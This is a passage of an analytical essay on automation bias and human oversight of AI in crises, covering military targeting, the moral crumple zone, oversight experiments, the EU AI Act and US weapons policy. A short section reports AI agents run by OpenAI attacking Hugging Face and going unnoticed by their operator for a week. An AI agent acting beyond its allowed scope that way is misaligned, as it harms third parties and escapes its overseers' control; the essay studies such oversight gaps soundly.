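A long chain of approvals can have the same effect. Several approvals are little more reliable than one if they all depend on the same unchecked entry. In the targeting process that Defense One describes, intelligence staff compile possible targets and lists of protected buildings, a specialist chooses weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planning and operations staff turn the list into orders. The lawyer may assume that intelligence staff have confirmed what a building is, while intelligence staff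 assume that someone later will look at a recent image.

People can also hand some of the responsibility to the machine. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids could weaken users' sense of moral agency. An Israeli officer who had used Lavender told the Guardian, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The same officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. Grief can distort judgement, so this is a serious argument, but it supports relying on the machine only if the machine is accurate and someone still checks it.

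### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The human operator of an automated system may bear most of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, as The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the people inside. The moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the organisation behind it, while the operator takes the blame.

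In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but decided not to charge the company. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. The driver was partly to blame, but prosecuting her did nothing to correct the company's failings.

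Fear of blame can push a reviewer towards either approving or rejecting a proposal. Suppose a reviewer thinks a machine's proposal is 70% likely to be wrong, and that a mistaken approval would do as much harm as a mistaken rejection. The reviewer should reject it. But if the organisation punishes mistaken rejections five times as severely, because anyone who approves can claim to have followed the system, the reviewer is safer approving any proposal that is less than 83% likely to be wrong, including this one. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk-assessment tools they doubted seem to have faced a similar incentive.

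After a scandal, the penalties may be reversed. If a mistaken approval now brings ten times as much blame as a mistaken rejection, the reviewer risks less blame by rejecting anything with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. This policy would be right if mistaken approvals also did ten times as much harm, but it would be a poor one for a hospital, where refusing sound advice can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice.

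Blame is useful when it matches the harm and the reviewer had the time and information to prevent that harm. A reviewer with 86 seconds per proposal cannot avoid blame by being more careful with each one. Their safest course may be to keep a record showing that they followed procedure, which protects them without making anyone else safer.

### The case for speed

Slow approval can also kill people. Take an invented example in which a system proposes sending ambulances to 1,000 suspected cardiac arrests, of which 950 are real. If a check delays each ambulance by two minutes and lowers a real patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, checking every proposal causes about 95 additional deaths and prevents at most 50 unnecessary journeys. When delay does this much harm, a dispatcher who approves at once may be doing what the checking rule requires.

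An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that an adversary willing to let machines decide will act much faster than one that requires a human decision. It makes the case first for cyber defence, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. According to one industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that takes two days to approve a repair is then exposed for longer than attackers typically need.

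Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Confirming from a recent photograph that a building is still a barracks, for example, takes far less work than searching a country for barracks. The Cipher Brief also poses a dilemma that overlooks this difference. If human reviewers repeat the machine's work, they defeat much of the purpose of using it, and if they don't, there is little point in having them. The dilemma is real only where no easy and informative check exists.

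The case for speed is strongest when the opportunity or the danger will soon pass. A crew facing an incoming missile gains nothing from a review that ends after impact. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at an event held by Palantir, Maven's developer, who said that reducing the time between finding and striking a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. That reduction matters for a mobile missile launcher, but much less for a fixed site on a list drawn up before the war, because the site will still be there tomorrow.

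A commander may still have good reason to strike many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them. This justifies striking quickly, but not necessarily reviewing the targets quickly, since staff can often review them in advance. The pace also fell after the first day in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If American commanders could accept a third of the opening pace for the rest of the campaign, they could perhaps have delayed some of the first day's less urgent strikes until someone had checked the targets.

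Matching an adversary's speed can also be dangerous when the machine's output is a warning of attack. In 1979 American officers needed about six minutes to find out that their screens were showing a test scenario. If both sides had arranged to respond within one minute, neither would have had time for the telephone calls that exposed the error.

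## Measures that reduce automation bias, and what they cost

Suppose an airline wants its pilots to stop shutting down healthy engines because of false fire warnings. It could require them to read the temperature gauge before the warning system names an engine, tell them how often warnings are false, or stage false warnings in the simulator. Any of these might prevent needless shutdowns, but each might also make pilots slower or less willing to act when an engine is on fire, and most warnings may be real. The airline therefore has to find out how pilots respond to true warnings as well as false ones.

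### Why rejecting more wrong advice can lower accuracy

Explanations that make a machine's answer easy to check can help people tell right advice from wrong. Measures that only make people more suspicious leave them more reluctant to follow any advice, right or wrong, and whether that helps depends on how accurate the machine is.

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Its users follow 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so they get 895 questions right: 855 by following the machine and 40 by rejecting its advice. Their employer then adds a warning, after which they follow 88% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They accept a third fewer wrong answers, 40 instead of 60, but they also reject 63 more right ones, so their total falls to 852.

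If the machine had been right only 700 times, the same change in behaviour would have raised the total from 785 to 796. Even with the better machine, the warning would be worthwhile if following a wrong answer were more than about three times (63/20) as harmful as rejecting a right one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this trade-off in an experiment that compared several ways of presenting an AI system's advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. People followed 67.8% of correct advice with one interface and 77.4% with another, but they overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with the first and only 35.4% with the second. Overall, about 62% of decisions were correct with the first interface and 67% with the second, while the system alone was right about 75% of the time. The researchers concluded that the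 interfaces changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

When people must answer before they see the machine's advice, they have their own judgement to compare with it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the system's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they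 had to wait 30 seconds for it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the suggestion was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

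Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and the ordinary ones (56%). A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the improvement on those alone would have raised the total by almost five points. It rose by only about one, which implies that people did somewhat worse with forcing when the suggestion was right (roughly 67% against 72%). They also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

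Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others when they had to both find the right ingredient and choose the best replacement. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient alone.

Participants in that experiment had no deadline. Swaroop and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, and put some of the participants under time pressure. Among those under pressure, participants who saw the advice immediately followed 59% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with 44% for those who decided before seeing it. But deciding first took 55 seconds per case instead of 41, and average scores were nearly the same (76% and 74%). At those speeds, a person treats about 22 patients in 20 minutes instead of 29. If leaving seven patients untreated would do more harm than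 treating a few badly, it is better to show the advice immediately.

An exploratory analysis suggests that it may be best to delay the advice only for people who tend to over-rely on the system. Under time pressure, these participants scored 70% on hard cases when they decided before they saw the advice, up from 55% when they saw it first. The others scored about the same on hard cases either way, and were faster when they saw the advice first.

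Forcing designs do not always reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing designs also do not always increase under-reliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, people doubted or needlessly corrected error-free output most often without a forcing design, although the differences were not statistically significant.

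### Warnings about error

A warning is meant to make people check more by raising their estimate of how often the machine is wrong. It takes only seconds to read.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark cells or more light cells. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with one mix of colours and right on the other 50.

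In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the ten samples where the system was wrong, students told the error rate made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told the accuracy and 29% for those told nothing. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two figures was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people a figure than for wording it in a particular way.

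The second experiment, with 198 people, warned some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Warned participants made errors on about 17% of the samples where the system was wrong, compared with 30% for unwarned participants. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning had almost no benefit while the system was giving advice (32% with the warning, 35% without). People who worked without the system made errors on only 4% of the same samples.

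The warning may have had a later benefit. After the researchers switched the system off, people who had used it without a warning still made its characteristic mistake on 24% of such samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned. The warned group's rate no longer differed significantly from that of people who had never used the system (6%), but it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's either.

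Participants may have needed to know which cases the system got wrong more than how often it was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had heard nothing about the system's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. With a warning that the system fails on samples with a nearly even mix of colours, they would have known when to look harder. None of the three experiments tested such a warning.

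The first experiment also found no sign that warnings led people to make more errors by rejecting correct advice. But the task was so easy that someone who ignored a correct suggestion would usually have reached the same answer alone. On a hard task, losing trust in the system could do much more harm. The experiments had no time limit, so they cannot show whether people would remember a warning under time pressure.

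### Practice with a machine that fails

Training can also show people how a machine fails. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, although many checks were still incomplete. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least. The experiment was small, so it is weak evidence on whether the training prevented commission errors.

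Such training lets people see a system fail for the first time where the failure can do no damage. Vicente and Matute cite other studies in which people who saw an AI system fail early followed its advice less. People can also end up relying on a system too little, like the forecasters who abandoned a good model after seeing its errors.

A realistic failure rate is hard to teach because a trainee might need hundreds of cases to see a few failures. If a trainer puts two failures into 20 cases, the trainee gets practice at spotting them, but also the impression that the machine is wrong 10% of the time. It would help to teach the signs of each failure, such as a fire warning with five normal indicators, and to include real fires in the same session. The trainee then practises telling false warnings from real ones instead of doubting every warning.

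In the smoke-filled corridor, everyone who had just seen the robot fail still followed it, which suggests that seeing a machine fail may not be enough to protect people under stress. But those participants had seen one failure without learning its cause or practising an alternative. A crew that has rehearsed what to do when a warning is false may do better.

### Test errors in ordinary work

Threat image projection software continues to show airport screeners simulated threats after their training ends. It adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which may make them search more thoroughly.

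The inspector in the earlier example had to find five weapons in 9,905 bags. Adding 100 false weapon images would raise the frequency of weapons to one in 94. The inspector would also learn about misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found support for this idea in laboratory search experiments published in 2007. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. But the frequency of targets mainly changed how willing people were to report one, not how well they could tell targets from harmless objects. More test images may therefore lead to more needless bag searches as well as fewer missed weapons.

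Finding a fake weapon doesn't show that someone would reject wrong advice. To test reliance on a decision aid, a hospital could occasionally label an image with a known tumour as clear and see whether the radiologist objects. Anthropic's planted commands were a similar test, although the company used them to measure attention, not to improve it. If staff caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 50% to 70%. The hospital would learn far more from this estimate than from a count of approvals, but the estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

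Reviewing test cases takes staff time, and somebody has to make sure no test affects a real patient or target. The test scenario that reached NORAD's live screens in 1979 shows how dangerous a mistake could be. People who expect tests may also mistake a real alarm for a test. Organisations should therefore run tests in quiet periods and stop them during emergencies.

### More time when the machine is unsure

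Giving people more time on every case would be expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed moving time from cases where the machine's confidence is high to cases where it is low.

The first experiment tested whether extra time helps people reject an AI system's errors. In it, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course while they could see the AI's prediction. On eight questions, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, and participants knew enough to tell that the reversed one was wrong. People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other questions they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped people recognise errors without making them more suspicious of the AI in general. The evidence is thin, though, because the confidence interval for the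 effect of time only just excludes zero.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested the proposal itself. Two groups had 25 seconds per question when the system's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of these groups also saw which it was. The other two groups had the same average time, either 17.5 seconds for every question or a random mix of 10 and 25. When the system's confidence was low and its answer was wrong, people who saw the confidence level were right 43.8% of the time. Those who had the extra time but did not see the confidence level were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the other two groups (about 36%).

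Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all four groups, and 62% for people who worked alone with 25 seconds per question. The group that did not see the system's confidence followed its confident predictions less often than the two comparison groups (84% against about 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these people came to distrust the system because it was always weakest on the questions they had the most time to answer. No group saw the system's confidence with equal time for every question, so it is unclear whether the extra time contributed to the 43.8%.

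This measure doesn't have to take more time in total, but it leaves people less time to catch mistakes that a machine makes with high confidence. It also works only if there is a queue of cases, because an officer who faces a single missile warning has no easier case to take time from.

### Advice only where it is likely to help

A machine can withhold its advice when people are likely to do better without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 people, who each estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. Participants made their own estimate first. In one group, a second program then determined whether to show them an algorithm's estimate, based on how often people in earlier experiments had done worse than the algorithm in similar cases. It showed the estimate 37% of the time.

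The group with selective advice scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect and large errors count heavily. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own scored 0.770, people who never saw it scored 0.719, and the algorithm alone scored 0.801. On a second scale, which counts errors in proportion to their size, the group with selective advice did slightly better than the algorithm.

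Selective advice also changed which errors people made. People given selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break the terms, compared with 42% for people who always saw advice. They wrongly predicted violations for 23% of the other defendants, compared with 38%. At the wider dataset's violation rate of about 30%, selective advice would lead to about 28 more missed violations and 106 fewer false predictions per 1,000 defendants. If a missed violation does more than about four times as much harm as a false prediction, selective advice does more harm overall than constant advice, despite the better score.

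In Noti and Chen's study, people accepted the advice 73.5% of the time when the program chose when to show it, compared with 30.5% when they always saw it. But they still accepted it 68.3% of the time when it was shown at random, so most of the increase seems to come from seeing advice less often rather than from getting better advice. This is risky because people may also follow rare advice more readily when it is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues found such an effect among people without a time limit, but not among those under time pressure.

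The response to an AI system that sometimes withholds advice also depends on the user. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. For one group, the system withheld its advice on two of the first six, and participants had heard that it would advise only when this was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. There, people in this group who considered themselves financially expert switched to the system's recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 38% for self-rated experts who had always received advice. Among other participants, the rate was 68% after withheld advice and 73% after constant advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

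All the advice in that experiment was good, so experts who would otherwise have ignored it did better by following it more often. The experiment does not show whether they would also have followed bad advice more often.

Withholding advice is riskier in a system that people rely on for warnings. A user may take "no advice available" to mean that nothing is wrong, much as some staff at Central Command reportedly did when Maven gave no warning. The system would have to make clear that it had not assessed the case.

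### Fitness for a crisis

Some of these measures take time during an emergency. Others happen beforehand, but depend on people under stress remembering what they learned.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost | Fitness for a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | People followed fewer wrong suggestions in two experiments, with no clear gain in total accuracy | 14 more seconds per case under time pressure | Usable if the delay is affordable; tested with a timer but no danger |
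| Warning about errors | Helped in two experiments, but not clearly in a third while people had advice | Possible distrust of good advice | Must come beforehand; untested under pressure |
| Training with failures | More checking in an experiment with 24 people | Training time and possible distrust | Promising because it causes no delay, but needs testing under stress |
| Planted test errors | Helped people find rare targets in laboratory searches; little evidence on rejecting wrong advice | Staff time and more false alarms | Useful beforehand; dangerous during an emergency |
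| More time when the machine is unsure | Caught more doubtful errors when people also saw the machine's confidence; no clear overall gain | Less time for confident mistakes | Suits a queue of cases, not a single urgent one |
| Advice only where likely to help | Better scores than constant advice among 1,096 people | More missed violations, and silence may mislead | Poor for alarms; untested in an emergency |

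Whether a delay is acceptable depends more on the decision than on the measure. A 30-second wait would have used up half the time the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado, and if the missile had been real, the crew might have died waiting. The same wait would have done little harm when staff approved the target list that included the school in Minab, but it would have helped only if they had used the time to look at a recent image.

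## What human oversight of AI in a crisis requires

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was overseeing a machine, and so were the staff who approved the target list that included the school in Minab. The crew had about a minute, while the staff could have checked the building in the weeks before the war. A requirement for "human oversight" is therefore too vague to be much use unless it specifies when a person steps in, what that person can see and what they can still stop.

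### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can approve a machine's action before it takes effect, watch the machine and intervene if necessary, or review its actions afterwards.

In a human-in-the-loop system, the machine cannot act until a person approves. In a crisis, that person must finish a useful check before the danger or opportunity has passed. If an air-defence system needs an answer within 60 seconds and the shortest useful check takes 90 seconds, the person can only guess or go along with the machine. Choosing a more careful person would not solve this, but a quicker check or an earlier warning might.

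In an arrangement often called a human on the loop, a machine acts without waiting for the person monitoring it. This avoids delay but makes the person's job harder, because they have to notice a problem without a prompt, understand it, and intervene in time. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this is close to what the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised" weapons, while a human in the loop roughly matches its "semi-autonomous" category. Changing a setting can move the same weapon from one category to the other, as automatic mode did with the Patriot unit that shot down the American F/A-18.

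Human intervention also has to work. In March 2019, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using, but the aircraft was already flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the trim wheel by hand. All 157 people on board died. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses the two 737 MAX crashes to criticise the assumption that people and machines will naturally make up for each other's weaknesses. Boeing expected pilots to handle unusual situations but had not trained them adequately to do so.

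People who review decisions afterwards have more time and often more evidence than those who made them, but they cannot undo a missile strike. In a crisis, their work helps only if it is quick enough to affect later decisions. If a system makes two errors a day, a review that finds the fault after one day lets two errors through, while a review that takes a month lets through about 60. The two Patriot accidents were ten days apart, which was long enough to warn other units about false tracks. However, a warning about the first accident might not have prevented the second, in which the missiles fired automatically.

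### Noticing that there is something to stop

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents' likely role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

These dates show that an organisation can have full authority over its agents and still not know that it needs to use that authority. They are not evidence of automation bias, because they don't show that anyone gave a machine's output too much weight.

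A machine can keep doing damage until people notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the machine. Suppose these steps take two hours, ten minutes and one minute. Halving the time to notice would save an hour, halving the time to decide would save five minutes, and a faster stop button would save less than a minute.

The target disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own role. Organisations that run agents may therefore need an easy way for outsiders to report harm, and records that let staff quickly check those reports against what their agents were doing. This is an inference from one incident, but both measures would take little effort compared with the damage they might prevent.

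### European rules

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal rule on automation bias. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and halt it "in a safe state". Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

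High-risk systems include software that prioritises emergency calls. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have applied to Maven's use in Iran even if the operators had been European.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. An emergency call centre that suspended its system during a flood would need staff who could prioritise calls without the software.

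None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in policing or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as reasons for changing the original rules. It also weakened a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff know enough about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do.

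Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that an organisation cannot avoid this restriction with a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

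In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated even if a person formally makes it, as long as they base it decisively on a machine's score. Citing this ruling, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act, make its staff aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This could matter after a disaster, if an agency has to decide thousands of claims for emergency aid and its staff approve whatever the software proposes.

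### Whether a duty of awareness can work

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it tackles the bias in the right place. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, while the deployer controls much of what causes it, including workload and training. A company that sells software to a hospital can design a clear display and write good instructions, but it can't stop the hospital from giving one nurse 300 alerts a night.

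This contrast probably overstates the mismatch. Article 14 also allows measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that Article 26 should require deployers to deal with automation bias too. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time for a check or a maximum number of decisions per person.

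Providers might satisfy the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that providers could protect themselves by making a system express more doubt than it should. The provider would then face less criticism for over-reliance. When staff rejected good advice, the deployer and the people affected by its decisions would bear the harm, which in an ambulance service could be a fatal delay.

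Enforcement is difficult because a single decision rarely proves automation bias. A dispatcher who followed one wrong recommendation may have had good reason to. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check the logs for suspiciously quick approvals. But in a crisis, acting at once may have been right, so experts would also need to know how long a useful check would have taken and what harm the delay would have caused.

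A provider can sometimes avoid Article 14 by judging for itself that its system is not high-risk. The Act allows this, for example, if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway. They want providers who claim the exemption to check the safeguards against automation bias first, and they want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The rules could then improve as the evidence does, but courts would have to decide between conflicting studies.

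### Military and nuclear rules

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. The policy also calls for realistic testing and for training suited to each system.

The directive applies only to weapons. It would therefore seem to exclude the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese cargo ship, and it may also exclude software that only compiles target lists, although both can determine where people use force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

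The policy may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but each revision could also remove a safeguard before anyone has learned whether it works.

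Congress may put some of the 2023 policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The draft would also require appropriate human judgement in attacks planned with AI and forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not explain what the required judgement would involve. An officer could therefore claim to have exercised it whether they had 20 seconds per target or an hour.

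At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

A person can control a decision and still depend heavily on a machine to make it. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people fully controlled any launch, and the danger came from the warnings they received. A leader who decided in five minutes, with one AI-generated assessment and no other evidence, would satisfy the 2024 statement. Protecting the decision therefore also requires protecting the leader's time and sources of information.

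### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

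Suppose a dispatch system wrongly gives low priority to 20 in every 1,000 emergency calls, and a city would accept no more than five such errors. Officials approve the system because they assume dispatchers will check its output and catch 75% of the errors, leaving five. But 17 remain if the dispatchers catch only 15%. The city has then adopted a system it would have rejected had it known this, and the dispatchers are likely to take the blame for the errors they missed.

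Green would require agencies to show, before the public reviews their plan, that an algorithm is appropriate for the task and that people can do the oversight proposed. Laux and Ruschemeier read the AI Act as already requiring effective oversight. This would partly answer Green, but only if regulators test whether the oversight works.

The EDPS largely shares Green's concern. It treats oversight as one safeguard among several and holds that oversight should not compensate for a defective system. It describes Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers are fallible and sometimes self-interested. Under this proposal, organisations would justify their use of a system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish test results. People affected could go to court. The proposal is compatible with Green's remedy, so the disagreement is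 mostly about whether better-designed oversight can justify adopting a system.

The false missile alarms are the best historical evidence against extending Green's argument to abandon human overseers. People caught those errors, which could otherwise have had catastrophic consequences. However, the American officers had other sensors to consult and people to call. Their success supports oversight under those conditions, but it is little evidence about how an overseer would do with only the machine's own output.

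Green's public review also takes time, and an agency that wants to use a new system during an emergency can't wait months for approval. It could limit the system to decisions that are easy to reverse until it has evidence that staff can supervise the system.

### Safe defaults and independent evidence

An approval step needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers, because the person may be injured, overloaded or cut off. The best default is whichever would do less harm on average, given how likely the machine is to be right and how bad each mistake would be.

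| Situation | Default if nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent asks to delete files | Keep the files | The task can usually wait, but the files may be impossible to recover |
| A car detects a person in the road | Brake | There is no time to ask |
| One warning system reports a missile attack | Alert crews and shelter people, but don't launch | People can reverse the first two steps |
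| An air-defence battery detects an apparent missile a minute away | Depends on the kind of attack and how many friendly aircraft are nearby | Firing may kill a friendly crew, and waiting may kill the battery's own |

These defaults are inferences from the harm each mistake could do, and no experiment described so far has tested them. Railways have long used a similar idea in devices that apply the brakes if a driver stops responding. These protect passengers if the driver faints, but not if the driver acknowledges every warning out of habit. In a war, an enemy could also exploit a default by jamming communications so that nobody can answer.

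The requirement for an independent source of evidence has the firmest support, since it follows from probability theory and such evidence exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The evidence must not depend on what it is used to check. MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of the aircraft's nose to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two, and comparing them could have revealed that one was faulty. For an AI agent, a record kept by the computer it acted on is stronger evidence than the agent's own log of its actions.

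A second reviewer who sees only the same evidence as the first may make the same errors, even if they judge the case separately. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately verify a match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. The EDPS recommends second reviewers more widely, and describes a version in which each person judges the case without knowing what the other decided. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals, but they did not work this way, so their results are not strong evidence against it.

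### Authority, practice and volume

Giving someone the power to stop a machine does not ensure that they will use it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could overrule its classifications, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also cites a study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

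Removing penalties is sensible, but there is less evidence that it is enough. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation has reported that pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable approaches that airline rules require them to abandon. Pilots who continue may be confident of landing safely or reluctant to cause a delay.

A promise not to penalize people for stopping also has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If only one stop in ten prevents an accident, stopping is still right when an accident would do more than nine times as much harm as a needless stop. If an employer disciplines people for needless stops, they will soon make fewer necessary ones too.

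Overseers who may have to take over need practice without the machine. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. Pilots' ability to diagnose problems seems to fade more than their ability to handle the aircraft, so practice should include working out what has failed. There is little evidence on how often people need to practise, and the evidence of skill loss among doctors is mixed.

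A person may be able to check a machine's answers without being able to do its work unaided. Someone who could never find a military target in a million satellite images may still see that one of them shows a school. The World Economic Forum article's claim that oversight stops being a safeguard once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided is therefore too strong. Practice without the machine is essential for people who must take over from it, but people who only check its answers mainly need practice at checking.

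The time a proper check takes limits how many proposals dispatchers can review. If a flood brings more than they can check, the service could reserve checks for the riskiest proposals or call in more staff. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards would help to find a fault, but the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. A strict cap would be dangerous if ambulances were never sent because nobody had checked the proposals to send them.

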